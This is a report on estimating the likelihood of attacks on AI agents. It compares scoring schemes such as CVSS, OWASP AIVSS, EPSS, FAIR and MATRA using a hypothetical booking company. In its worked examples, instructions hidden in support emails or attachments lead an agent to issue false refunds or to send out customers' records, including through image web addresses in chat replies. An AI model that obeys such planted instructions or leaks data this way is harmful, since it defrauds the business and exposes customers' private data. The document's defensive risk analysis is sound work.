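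Version 4.0 has one input that comes closer to this, exploit maturity, which records whether attackers are already using a flaw, whether a working demonstration exists, or neither. If the assessor leaves this optional input blank, the calculation assumes that attackers are already using the flaw. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* also defines a field for whether an attacker could automate the attack, but it is one of the supplemental fields, which don't affect the score.

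The questions about difficulty are relevant to how likely an attack is to succeed, since an attack that needs no account has one less step that can fail. But no part of the score estimates how many attempts a particular organisation will face.

### How OWASP adapts CVSS for agents

*Why We Need OWASP's AIVSS*, published by Lakera, which sells AI security products, argues that CVSS is poorly suited to attacks in which one weakness unlocks another, and even less suited to software that plans and acts. OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to address these problems. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8, released on 19 March 2026, in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

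AIVSS starts from a CVSS score and adds to it according to how much freedom and power the agent has. An assessor rates ten factors at 0, 0.5 or 1. The right-hand column below gives OWASP's ratings for one of its worked examples, in which an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate results.

| Factor | What earns a full point | Rating in the example |
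|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts on live or critical systems without human approval | 0.5 |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools | 0 |
| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive its plans and tool calls | 1 |
| Context | Bases its decisions on many signals from its surroundings | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Varies widely in what it does, with weak safeguards | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
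| Persistence | Keeps memories from one session to the next | 1 |
| Identity | Can take on different roles while running | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Coordinates with other agents in complex ways | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 1 |

The ratings add up to 6.5. They go into two formulas:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

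AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The CVSS score in this example is only 2.1, because the attack is difficult and the direct damage is slight. With OWASP's default threat multiplier of 0.97, the uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98. The example assumes weak controls, so the mitigation factor is 1. Adding the uplift to the CVSS score gives 7.08, which rounds to 7.1 and moves the flaw from low severity to high.

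The threat multiplier is the input that most clearly reflects the chance of attack. It is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a demonstration exists and 0.50 if the flaw is purely theoretical. It applies only to the uplift, so it has little influence when the CVSS score is already high. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the CVSS score is 9.4 and the factors sum to 9. The final score would be 9.9 if attackers were using the flaw and 9.7 if it were purely theoretical, and both are critical. For the assistant with the shifted goal, treating the flaw as theoretical instead of actively exploited would lower the score from 7.2 to 4.7, which is medium.

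OWASP sets the default at 0.97 because it considers the gap between a demonstration and an attack negligible. Injected instructions are often ordinary language that anyone can copy, and attackers can use AI to turn a published description into a working attack. Attackers may be able to act that quickly, but it doesn't follow that they will. For software in general, VulnCheck (2026) counted public exploit code for more than 10,000 of the flaws catalogued in 2025, but attackers had used only about 1% of that year's flaws by the end of December. VulnCheck also reports that much of the AI-generated exploit code didn't work. EchoLeak doesn't show whether attackers would use a published flaw in an agent, because Microsoft fixed it before it became public.

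The mitigation factor reflects the controls in place, so it relates to the probability that an attack succeeds. It is 1.00 for weak controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. OWASP describes the lower limit of 0.67 as provisional and based on consensus. A control that stops 95% of attempts and one that stops 99.9% might both count as strong, although the second lets through one-fiftieth as many.

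Some of the ten factors also affect whether an attack would work. Autonomy does, because a person who approves each action may catch a bad one. Non-determinism does too, but it can lower the score when an attack is more reliable. If the assistant in the example were fully deterministic and the attack worked every time, it would get 0 for that factor and its score would fall from 7.1 to 6.3, which would move the flaw from high to medium.

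AIVSS doesn't count attempts, and its scores don't rank severity finely either. OWASP tells assessors to treat scores in the same band as equivalent and not to average scores, since a step from 5 to 6 needn't mean the same as a step from 9 to 10. Seven of its ten worked examples are rated critical and the other three high. OWASP chose these examples to illustrate serious risks, but a company with similar results would still have to decide which of its seven critical items to tackle first. The ten factors may be more useful than the total. In the example, they suggest that the assistant's long memory and its ability to change its own goals deserve attention before the original flaw.

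### How software security came to count attacks

Teams that patch ordinary software faced the same problem earlier and on a larger scale. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*, a rule to fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more can cover over half of all published flaws, most of which nobody will exploit.

CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, criticised CVSS in 2018 and published an alternative, the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), in 2019. SSVC is a decision tree in which the assessor answers a few multiple-choice questions to decide how urgently to act. For EchoLeak, CISA answered that nobody was known to be exploiting it, that an attacker could automate it, and that the technical impact would be total. These answers show both the high impact and the lack of known attacks, which the single CVSS score of 9.3 does not.

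The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which also began in 2019, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a published flaw within the next 30 days. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a machine-learning model updates the estimates daily using about 1,400 signals, including exploit databases and threat reports. Version 5, from June 2026, covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security, whose team helped create EPSS, tested how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest, on a scale where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Version 5 scored 0.633, and the previous version scored 0.514.

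CISA took the more direct approach of listing flaws that attackers have already used. SecurityWeek dates its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue to 2021, when CISA also ordered US federal agencies to fix the listed flaws by set deadlines. A new directive from CISA (2026), issued on 10 June, tells agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer the rest. *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a blog post on the directive, gives its four questions:

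- Is the affected system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

The four questions have two possible answers each, which gives the 16 tiers that Tenable describes. Deadlines are 3, 14 or 60 days, and in the most urgent tier agencies must also check for signs that an attacker has already got in. The fourth question covers severity, which still affects the order but no longer determines it alone.

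Attackers use a small share of flaws. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. The number of exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous six months, but the number of published flaws rose by 45%. The 1.4% isn't the share of flaws that will ever be exploited, because the 495 include older flaws and attackers will exploit some of the new ones later. VulnCheck's figure of 1% for 2025 also leaves out flaws that will be exploited later.

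Even an exploited flaw may never affect a given organisation. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of exploited flaws never showed up in more than 1 in 5,000 organisations, and fewer than 5% reached more than 1 in 10.

The lists also miss exploited flaws. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 of the exploited flaws in Garrity's count against its own canaries, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. VulnCheck has a commercial interest in showing that its list is longer, but a flaw's absence from CISA's catalogue is still weak evidence that nobody is using it.

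### What an equivalent for agents would need

The booking company can already use these tools for part of its deployment. Garrity's count includes 28 exploited flaws in AI products, among them agents and the software that connects them to models. If the coding agent runs on a package with a flaw that has a CVE number, the company can look up that flaw's EPSS score, but the refund tool has no such score.

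One reason is that a CVE number identifies a flaw in a product that many organisations share. EchoLeak qualified because it affected a single Microsoft service. The route from a stranger's email to the booking company's refund tool exists because of how this company set up its agents, and a dishonest customer who invents a complaint doesn't need a flaw. An assessor can evidently score a scenario in AIVSS without a CVE, since none of OWASP's ten worked examples cites one, although Spektion, a security vendor, writes that AIVSS depends on a published CVE. Shared statistics would still need a common way to describe scenarios, such as "outsider's email, agent with a payment tool, no human approval", so that one company's incidents could inform another's estimate.

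Attacks on agents are also harder to detect. An exploit for ordinary software often has a recognisable form that a decoy machine can record, but a persuasive refund request and the payment it causes both look routine. Somebody has to read the conversation to see that an attack took place. Companies would then have to report these incidents along with the number of messages their agents handled, because ten false refunds in 1,000 emails is a much higher rate than ten in a million.

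A patch often closes a software flaw completely, but training a model to resist injections only lowers their chance of success, by an amount that varies with the model and the attacker. An estimate for agents would have to specify the model and controls, and would go out of date when either changed.

EchoLeak shows how EPSS, a score built for ordinary software, can mislead when applied to AI agents. More than a year after Microsoft fixed the flaw for all customers, GCVE still showed an EPSS probability of about 7% that it would be exploited in the following 30 days, higher than for 94% of flaws. Microsoft hosts the service, so customers had nothing to patch. The score may reflect how much people had written about the flaw.

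A decision tree would probably be the easiest of the three to adapt, because it needs categories rather than a large body of incident data. OWASP is drafting an SSVC companion to AIVSS. The booking company could write a rough version now by asking whether outsiders' text reaches the agent, whether anyone has seen this kind of attack outside a laboratory, whether an attacker could automate it, and how much the agent could change using its tools. The answer to the second question would often be "unknown", which the company should keep separate from "no".

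### The argument for ranking by severity

There is still a serious argument for ranking threats by severity. Some losses are irreversible, nobody knows how likely new attacks are, and even one failure that causes the worst harms is unacceptable. On this view, an organisation should deal with the worst outcomes first, however unlikely they seem.

The first premise is correct, and expected loss can hide it. The $1 million theft from the earlier example has a 1-in-50 chance of happening each year, so its expected loss is $20,000 a year, which sounds affordable. But if the booking company has only $600,000 in reserve, the theft would end the business, and there would be no later years to average out the loss. The chance of such a theft within ten years is about 18%.

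This reasoning depends on the annual chance being 1 in 50. If it were 1 in 50,000, the chance over ten years would be about 0.02%, and the company would do better to focus on other risks. Irreversibility is a reason to give a loss more weight than its average suggests, but the probability still matters.

The second premise is that severity can be known and likelihood can't. An engineer can establish how much the refund tool could pay out, while nobody has long records of attacks on agents, and adversaries change their methods in response to controls. But severity also takes judgement, as the two scores for EchoLeak show, and leaving likelihood out implicitly assumes that the differences in likelihood between threats are small enough to ignore. A rough range is often enough to compare them. If false refund claims arrive every week and a particular sabotage might happen between once in ten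 years and once in a thousand, the company knows which will happen more often. The premise is strongest when the ranges overlap too much to rank the threats, and severity is then a sensible way to choose.

Experience with ordinary software gives little support to the argument that skilled attackers look for the most damaging route and that severity is therefore a fair guide to likelihood. More than half of published flaws have high or critical severity scores, but attackers use very few of them. Thieves who want cash have no particular reason to prefer the attack that would do a travel company the most harm.

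The third premise, that one failure is too many, fits some harms, such as revealing a traveller's location to someone who means to kill them. For these harms, the aim must be to make any failure as unlikely as possible, which requires knowing which routes are most likely. Suppose that each year there is a 1 in 50 chance that a package installed by the coding agent destroys the booking system with malicious code, and a 1 in 2,000 chance that a state-backed group does so with a stolen staff account. The outcome is the same, so we can't rank the two routes by severity. Halving the first chance removes 1 percentage point of annual risk, and halving the second removes 0.025 of a point.

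The argument does justify keeping a separate list of losses that the company refuses to risk for convenience, and ordering the work on that list by likelihood. The list has to be short. Almost any agent with broad tools could in theory do something terrible, and if the company listed every such possibility, it would again have to choose among many critical items.

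## Likelihood and how to calculate it

"A 10% chance of a false refund" could mean that one hostile email in ten gets money out of the booking company, or that the company has a one-in-ten chance of paying any false refunds this year. If 600 hostile emails reach the support agent in a year, the first meaning gives 60 false refunds a year and the second gives roughly one every ten years. People use "likelihood" for both, so every figure needs a unit, either per attempt or per year.

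### The rate formulas

The two units are connected by a multiplication:

effect rate = attempt rate × success probability

Multiplying the attempt rate, in attempts per year, by the success probability, in effects per attempt, gives a result in effects per year. For the emails with hidden refund instructions, 600 × 1.5% gives nine effects per year.

An effect rate can be greater than 1, so it isn't a probability. A company that wants to know the chance of being hit at all needs a second formula, in which e is about 2.718:

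chance of at least one effect in a year = 1 − e^(−effect rate)

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. For 600 attempts with a 1.5% chance of success each, the exact probability that all of them fail is 0.0115%, and the approximation gives 0.0123%.

| Effect rate (per year) | Chance of at least one effect in a year |
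|---|---|
| 0.02 (once in 50 years) | 2% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 9 | 99.99% |

The two columns show almost the same number when effects are rare. The chance of at least one effect is less useful for ranking frequent threats, because a threat that causes nine effects a year and one that causes 90 are both practically certain to cause at least one. The effect rate is therefore better for ranking.

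The second formula also assumes that effects occur independently and at a steady rate. Suppose instead that a customer finds a wording that works and posts it online, so false refunds come in bursts of nine, once a year on average. The effect rate is still nine a year, but the chance of at least one false refund falls from 99.99% to 63%.

### How NIST, FAIR and OWASP divide likelihood

The older rating methods all divide likelihood into smaller parts, though only some of them keep the units.

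NIST has assessors rate the likelihood that someone will initiate an attack (or that an accident will occur), rate the likelihood that the attack or accident will do harm once it has begun, and then combine the two ratings. The first rating corresponds to the attempt rate and the second to the success probability. NIST also asks them to specify a time frame, such as the next six months or the next year.

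Each rating runs from very low to very high. For accidents, NIST defines "low" as less than once a year but more than once in 10 years, "moderate" as 1 to 10 times a year, and "high" as 10 to 100 times a year. For attacks, it defines the ratings only in words, and "high" means that the adversary is "highly likely" to start one. An assessor could reasonably give that rating both to a customer who tries once a year and to one who tries every day.

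The overall likelihood is then read from a lookup table, which has a logical fault that the FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* identifies. If the likelihood of an attack is moderate and the attack would almost certainly do harm, the table rates the overall likelihood as high. But harm from an attack can't be more likely than the attack. The overall rating is higher than the rating for initiation in seven of the table's 25 cells.

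NIST says in a footnote that its likelihood is a score based on evidence and judgement, not a likelihood in the strict statistical sense. The FAIR Institute replies that this makes no difference, unless "moderate" means different things in different tables. The institute promotes a rival method, but its objection can be checked against the table and seems right. The problem is clearest for accidents. An error that happens five times a year and always does harm causes five harmful events a year, yet the table puts it in the band that NIST defines elsewhere as 10 to 100 times a year.

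The rival method is Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which The Open Group, an industry standards consortium, publishes as a standard. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* defines three quantities, each with a unit:

- contact frequency: how many times a year the threat source comes into contact with the asset
- probability of action: the chance that a contact turns into an attempt
- susceptibility (also called vulnerability): the chance that an attempt causes a loss

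The attempt rate is the product of the first two factors, and susceptibility is the probability that an attempt succeeds. If the support agent reads 60,000 emails a year and 1% contain a hidden refund instruction, there are 600 attempts a year.

The Open Group says three things influence a person's decision to act: how much they expect to gain, how much effort they expect to spend, and how likely they think they are to get caught. Motive enters the likelihood calculation here, as a matter of degree.

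Analysts don't always have to estimate all three quantities. The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) recommends working from the top down and estimating contact and action separately only if a proposed control would change one of them or the decision-maker asks. For the booking company, making customers log in before they can write to the agent would reduce contact. A notice that the company reports fraud to the police might reduce action. A limit on refunds would change neither directly, so a single estimate of the attempt rate would be enough.

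Analysts can estimate susceptibility from records, as the share of attempts that succeeded. Without records, they compare the attacker's capability with the strength of the controls, both expressed as percentiles of the attacking population. The Open Group warns that analysts tend to focus on the most capable attackers, who may be only a small part of that population, and so think "in terms of possibility rather than probability". Percentiles are hard to apply to agents because nobody has a scale for how persuasive an email is to a language model, so counting successes is probably more practical.

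OWASP's Risk Rating Methodology, which predates agents and was written for web applications, estimates likelihood by averaging eight factors. The assessor scores each from 0 to 9. Four cover the attackers' skill, motive, opportunity and group size. The other four cover how easy the weakness is to find, how easy it is to exploit, how widely known it is, and how likely the organisation is to notice an attack. An average below 3 counts as low likelihood, and 6 or above counts as high.

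Averaging lets a high score for one factor offset a low score for another. If motive scores 1, meaning little or no reward, and the other seven factors score 9, the average is 8. That counts as a high likelihood, even though people rarely attack something for no reward. Multiplying probabilities instead would bring the result close to zero whenever the probability of action was close to zero.

| Method | Attempt rate | Success probability | How the parts combine | Unit of the result |
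|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Likelihood of initiation | Likelihood of adverse impact | Lookup table | None (a score) |
| FAIR | Contact frequency × probability of action | Susceptibility | Multiplication | Losses per year |
| OWASP | Partly covered by motive, opportunity and group size | Partly covered by skill and the four weakness factors | Average | None (a score) |

### MATRA, a rating method for agents

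These methods were designed for systems in which only people and ordinary programs act. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) adapts NIST's approach to agents and applies it to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In its example, a fictional developer runs an online booking platform alone (this is not the booking company used in this report). The assistant takes instructions through the messaging app Telegram, answers customers' emails, runs commands on the developer's computer, and can read and change the live customer database.

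The assessor first draws a data flow diagram and lists this deployment's seven assets. The business owner then rates the impact of losing each asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability as low, moderate or high. This produces nine impact scenarios, eight of them rated high, so severity alone does little to rank them.

Next comes a filter. The assessor keeps a threat source only if it has a credible motive and a workable route to the system. Four remain:

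- a malicious customer, with low capability, who can write to the support address
- a competitor, with moderate capability, who wants customer data or source code
- an opportunistic outsider, with low to moderate capability, who plants instructions on web pages
- accident, which has no capability rating and covers errors by the model

The assessor draws an attack tree for each impact scenario, with the impact at the top. The next level lists the objectives, all of which an attacker must achieve to cause the impact. Each objective branches into techniques, and each technique branches into vectors, which are the specific routes that exist in this system, such as an instruction hidden in a support email.

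Each vector gets two ratings. *Capability fit* compares the threat source's capability with the skill that the vector requires. The fit is high if the source is skilled enough, moderate if it falls one grade short, and low if it falls two grades short. *Residual success likelihood* is the chance that the vector works despite the existing controls. A table combines them:

| Capability fit | Residual success low | Residual success moderate | Residual success high |
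|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| High | Moderate | High | High |

For each objective, the assessor takes the highest rating among its vectors, assuming that the attacker picks the easiest route. The lowest of these objective ratings is the scenario's likelihood, because the attacker has to achieve every objective. The assessor then counts low, moderate and high as 1, 2 and 3, and multiplies likelihood by impact to get a risk score between 1 and 9.

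### A customer's email and a faulty update

In the case Van hamme and colleagues work through most fully, a malicious customer sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. The instructions tell the assistant to look up other customers' records and send them out. The customer's two objectives are to take control of the assistant's behaviour and to get the data out of the system.

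By default, both objectives rate high. The developer has to let the assistant read customers' emails, so nothing stops the instructions from arriving, and the assistant has several ways to send data. The impact is also high because of privacy law, so the risk score is 9.

The developer could run the assistant's commands in a sandbox with no network connection. This would stop a command from uploading the data, but the email tool runs outside the sandbox, so the assistant could still email the data. The assistant could also put the data in the web address of an image in its Telegram reply. The app would fetch the image automatically and deliver the data to the attacker. The score would stay at 9 because the highest rating within the objective wouldn't change.

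Two further controls bring the score down to 3. An allow-list limits which addresses the assistant can email, and output sanitising removes or rewrites web addresses that carry encoded data. Every remaining route for sending data out then rates low. Control of the assistant's behaviour still rates high, but the objective with the lowest rating determines the likelihood.

The drop to 3 also depends on a judgement about skill. In the combination table, a vector with low residual success has a low overall likelihood only if the capability fit is moderate or low. For a low-capability customer, the fit is that low only if getting the data out requires at least moderate skill. If it required only low skill, the fit would be high, the likelihood would be moderate, and the score would be 6 with the same controls. An assessor could easily choose either skill rating, since the customer only has to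 write the instruction and the assistant does the technical work.

In the other case, which has no attacker, the developer asks the assistant to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The assistant writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition that the booking is unpaid, so the command also cancels paid bookings. Customers receive false cancellation notices, the payment system tries to issue refunds, and the sales reports are wrong.

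Here too, the model has to write a wrong command and the command has to change the data. Van hamme and colleagues rate the first as moderate and the second as high, since the assistant can write to the database freely. The likelihood is the lower of the two ratings, moderate, and the impact is high, so the risk score is 6. If the assistant had a read-only account, the second rating would fall to low and the score to 3, but the assistant could no longer cancel the unpaid bookings, which is what the developer wanted it to do. Van hamme and colleagues suggest instead that a person confirm each change before it becomes permanent.

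The impact rating in this case is questionable. The impact table rates accidental damage to the database's integrity as moderate and deliberate damage as high. The method assigns each scenario the highest rating from any threat source, so the faulty update gets the attacker's rating even though it is an accident. With a moderate rating, it would score 4 instead of 6.

The faulty update needs different controls from the email attack. The sandbox, for example, does nothing against the update because the assistant has to reach the database to do its job.

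### Where the ratings go wrong

MATRA treats intent as a yes-or-no filter. Once a threat source passes, MATRA does not record how often it attempts an attack, and greater capability can only raise its rating.

Suppose the booking company rates a path that needs moderate skill and has moderate residual success. A state-backed group has high capability, so its fit and likelihood are both high. A dishonest customer has low capability, so both are moderate. If the impact is high in both cases, the group scores 9 and the customer scores 6. But if the group tries once in 20 years and succeeds half the time, its effect rate is 0.025 a year. If customers make 600 attempts a year and 1.5% succeed, their effect rate is 9 a year, 360 times as high.

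Van hamme and colleagues seem aware that frequency matters. They call the malicious customer the most realistic adversary because the customer has easy access and a clear motive, but their score doesn't include this judgement. For accidents, they already cap the result at the event's inherent likelihood, however weak the controls are. An assessor could rate how often each adversary tries and use that rating as a cap in the same way. This would be arithmetically correct, since an adversary can't cause effects more often than it tries.

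Taking the highest rating within an objective can also understate the likelihood that a persistent attacker succeeds. Suppose ten paths lead to the same objective, each with a 10% chance of success. The highest rating is 10%, which is correct for an attacker who tries only one path. But if an attacker tries all ten and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The actual chance may be between 10% and 65%, because the paths often lead to the same model, and a model that ignores an instruction in an email may well ignore it on a web page too.

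The rule for combining objectives errs in the opposite direction, because taking the lowest rating overstates the likelihood. If an attack has two independent steps that each succeed half the time, it succeeds 25% of the time, but the rule gives 50%. With the hidden refund instructions, the agent obeyed 10% of the emails it read, 75% of those led to a valid request, and the payment system paid 20% of the requests. Multiplying these rates gives 1.5%, or nine false refunds in 600 attempts. Taking the lowest gives 10%, or 60 false refunds.

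It would be convenient if the two errors cancelled out, but they can reverse a ranking:

| Attack | Structure | Highest-then-lowest rule | Calculated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two objectives, each with ten paths at 10% | 10% | 42% |
| B | Two objectives, each with one path at 50% | 50% | 25% |

The rule ranks B above A, but A is more likely to succeed if the attacker tries every path and the outcomes are independent. MATRA has the same problem, but it is harder to see because MATRA uses words instead of percentages.

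Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths exist. They suggest that assessors also look at the full set of feasible paths, and they leave a formal way to combine them for future work. Until someone provides one, an assessor who has percentages can multiply the steps along each path. Each percentage has to be the chance of a step given that the earlier steps succeeded, and then the multiplication is correct even if the steps aren't independent. The company can add up effect rates across paths as long as it counts each attempt only once. (Adding across agents that share a tool raises further problems, which come later.)

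### Whether an easy attack is a likely one

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) replaces the verbal ratings with numbers from CVSS, the severity scoring system for software flaws. Its example is a healthcare assistant that answers patients and clinicians and can look up medical records. The paper uses attack-defence trees, which are attack trees with each control attached to the steps it makes harder.

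Each step gets an exploitability score, which is the part of CVSS version 3.1 that measures how easy an attack is:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each factor is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. An attack that works over a network, is simple, and needs no account or user action gets the highest possible score, 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. To score a step in the tree, Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a similar published software flaw and reuse its ratings.

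In their prompt injection example, an attacker first needs a way to put text in front of the model. Malware on a user's machine scores 3.89, a stolen login and a malicious authorised user each score 2.84, intercepted traffic scores 2.22 and a stolen access key scores 2.07. Any one of these is enough, so the first stage gets the highest score, 3.89. The second stage, delivering the malicious prompt, also scores 3.89. The path gets the lower of the two stage scores, so it scores 3.89 too. They add the impact only once, at the end, which gives a severity of 7.5 out of 10.

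They then recalculate the path with controls in place. Guardrails on the prompts reduce the exploitability to 2.22, and stronger protection of all five entry points reduces it to 1.62. Adding human approval for risky actions on top of both leaves it at 1.62, because only the lowest-scoring stage counts under the lowest-score rule. If the stages' probabilities were multiplied instead, a person who caught half of the bad prompts would halve the success probability.

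Nagaraja and Bahsi estimate likelihood from exploitability, because a system still being designed has no incident records, whereas many known flaws have CVSS ratings. They think an estimate without a source like CVSS would be vague.

Ease affects likelihood somewhat, since people are more willing to try something that takes little effort. But exploitability, like the full CVSS score, does not measure how many people will try. The malicious user scores lower than malware because needing an account counts as an obstacle. In a hospital, every clinician already has an account, so the number of resentful clinicians matters more than the difficulty of getting an account.

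Monitoring also doesn't change the exploitability score, because it doesn't make an individual attack harder. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat it as a separate measure that limits the damage. In FAIR, by contrast, the fear of getting caught lowers the probability of action, so monitoring that attackers know about could reduce the number of attempts.

The scores also don't work as probabilities. A fall from 3.89 to 1.62 is a 58% reduction, but it doesn't mean that 58% fewer attacks will succeed. Many of the untreated paths in the study score near 7.5, since most are simple network attacks with the same impact weight. Nagaraja and Bahsi say that equal scores don't mean equal operational risk and that the scores are mainly for comparison. The method can therefore help a designer decide where on a path to put a control, but it does little to help the booking company decide which adversary to rank first.

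### Risk matrices and coarse scales

MATRA's last step combines likelihood and impact ratings in a grid known as a risk matrix. Louis Anthony Cox's mathematical analysis of these grids, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), argues that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Such a matrix can give very different risks the same rating, or rate the smaller of two risks higher.

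Suppose the booking company defines a moderate likelihood as one to ten times a year, a moderate impact as $1,000 to $10,000, and a high impact as anything above $10,000.

| Threat | Effects a year | Loss per effect | Expected loss a year | MATRA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded invoices | 9 | $9,000 | $81,000 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Diverted payments | 2 | $11,000 | $22,000 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

The diverted payments rank first, although their expected loss is about a quarter of that from the padded invoices. The diverted payments lie just above one boundary, while the padded invoices lie just below two.

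Cox's most serious finding is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for hazards whose frequency falls as their severity rises. Its user would then make better decisions by choosing at random. Agent deployments may well fit this pattern, since small refund frauds are common and large thefts are rare. The finding doesn't establish that every matrix performs this badly.

The case for coarse scales is that the inputs are poor. Van hamme and colleagues rely on expert judgement and say that they limit its subjectivity by using deliberately coarse grades and rating every node so that others can check the ratings. Managers can also follow a three-grade scale without training. The Open Group, which publishes FAIR, similarly criticises tools that report results more precisely than their inputs justify. An expert may be able to tell an attack that arrives weekly from one that arrives once in ten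 years, even if they can't tell a 3% success probability from a 5% one.

This is a good reason to avoid decimal places, but not to combine grades with a lookup table. The booking company can use coarse grades and still do correct arithmetic if each grade is a power of ten. It would round the attempt rate to 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 a year and the success probability to 10%, 1% or 0.1%, then multiply. For the hidden refund instructions, 600 attempts round to 1,000 and 1.5% rounds to 1%, which gives ten effects a year, compared with nine from the unrounded figures. The rounded result won't always be this close, but it is in effects per year and can't show more effects than attempts.

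### Asking experts for ranges

The company still needs numbers to round, and many will come from people's judgement. It is better to ask each person for a range than for a single best guess, which doesn't show how unsure they are.

Before experts estimate likelihood, the question has to be worded so that everyone understands it in the same way. The Open Group recommends writing a loss scenario, a sentence that states who bears the loss, the asset, the threat source, what the source does and the loss that results. An example is "An outsider posing as a supplier sends the billing agent a false invoice, and the booking company pays it." The experts can then estimate how many such invoices will reach the agent next year and what share of them it will pay.

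A workable procedure would be:

1. Ask people about what they know. The accounts team can estimate how many false invoices arrive, and the engineers can estimate how many would get through.
2. Have each person write down a low and a high figure privately, before any discussion, so that the most senior person doesn't set the answer. They should be 90% sure that the true value lies between the two.
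3. Test each range with a bet. Offer the choice between a prize if the true value falls inside the range and the same prize with a 90% chance from a lottery. Somebody who prefers the lottery isn't 90% sure and should widen the range.
4. Discuss the reasons for large differences, and let people revise their figures.
5. Write down the final ranges, the reasons for them and the evidence behind them.

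The company could rate its evidence on the scale NIST uses for the relevance of a threat. "Confirmed" means the organisation has seen the event itself, "expected" means its peers or partners have, and "possible" means only that a somewhat credible source has described it. Recording the evidence rating separately prevents a vivid description of an attack from leading to a high estimate of its frequency.

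Suppose the accounts team expects between 20 and 200 false invoices a year, and the engineers expect between 0.2% and 5% of them to succeed. Multiplying the two low figures gives 0.04 effects a year, and multiplying the two high figures gives 10. That range is too wide, because the true values are unlikely to be both at the low end or both at the high end of their ranges.

A computer can draw a random value from each range, multiply the two and repeat this thousands of times. This requires choosing a distribution, which specifies how likely different values in a range are. The Open Group's *O-RA Standard* once had analysts state their confidence in their most likely value separately, but now they express it through their choice of distribution. A lognormal distribution, in which doubling and halving are equally likely, suits quantities that could be wrong by a factor of ten. If both ranges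 are lognormal and independent, 90% of the results fall between about 0.09 and 4.6 effects a year.

The median is 0.6 effects a year, but the average is 1.3 because a few very high values raise it. Expected loss depends on the average, so a company that used the median would underestimate that loss by about half.

The estimates are of little use unless somebody checks them later. The Open Group calls a risk measurement accurate if the actual result lies within the estimated range. The company can check an estimated number of attempts after a year. If 310 false invoices arrive, the range of 20 to 200 was wrong. Estimates for rare events are much harder to check, since a year without an earthquake doesn't show whether the chance was 10% or 20%.

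It helps to check many ranges together. If the company's experts have given 20 ranges at 90% confidence, about 18 should contain the true value. If only 12 do, the experts are overconfident, and the company should widen their remaining ranges before using them.

Even at a rate of three effects a year, there is a 5% chance of seeing none in a given year. So if the billing agent pays no false invoices in its first year, the company can be fairly confident that the rate was below three, assuming it would have noticed any. That rules out only the top of the range from 0.09 to 4.6. Attempts are more common than effects, so counting attempts will narrow the estimate sooner.

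## How often attackers try

Until the booking company has a year of its own records, it can estimate attempts from attackers' incentives. Someone has to decide to make each attempt, so the company can ask what that person would gain, how much money and effort the attempt would take, and whether an easier crime would gain them as much. Many attacks would work but aren't worth attempting, so nobody carries them out.

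### Why feasible attacks don't happen

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain why most internet users come to no harm. A survey cited in the paper found that 90% of people shared passwords between accounts and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates suggest that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year.

Their explanation is that criminals who attack strangers in bulk have to make a profit on average, across everyone they attack. For an attack on N people:

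profit = (1 − b) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + p_N G_N) − C(N)

Each p is the chance that a particular person falls for the attack, and each G is what the attacker would gain from that person. C(N) is the cost of attacking all N people, and b is the chance that a bank or another service stops the fraud afterwards.

Florêncio and Herley consider a thief who tries to get into bank accounts by guessing that the password is the name of the customer's dog. They suppose that 1% of customers use such a password, and that a program could find the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. The thief then gets into one account for every million people attacked. If that account holds $100, the average gain is a hundredth of a cent per person attacked. If 100 thieves have the same idea, they all get into the same account, so each thief's average gain falls by a factor of 100.

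The customer who uses the dog's name is therefore fairly safe, because too few other people do the same to make the attack worthwhile. The thief can't tell beforehand which customers the attack will work on, so he also spends resources on every attempt that fails.

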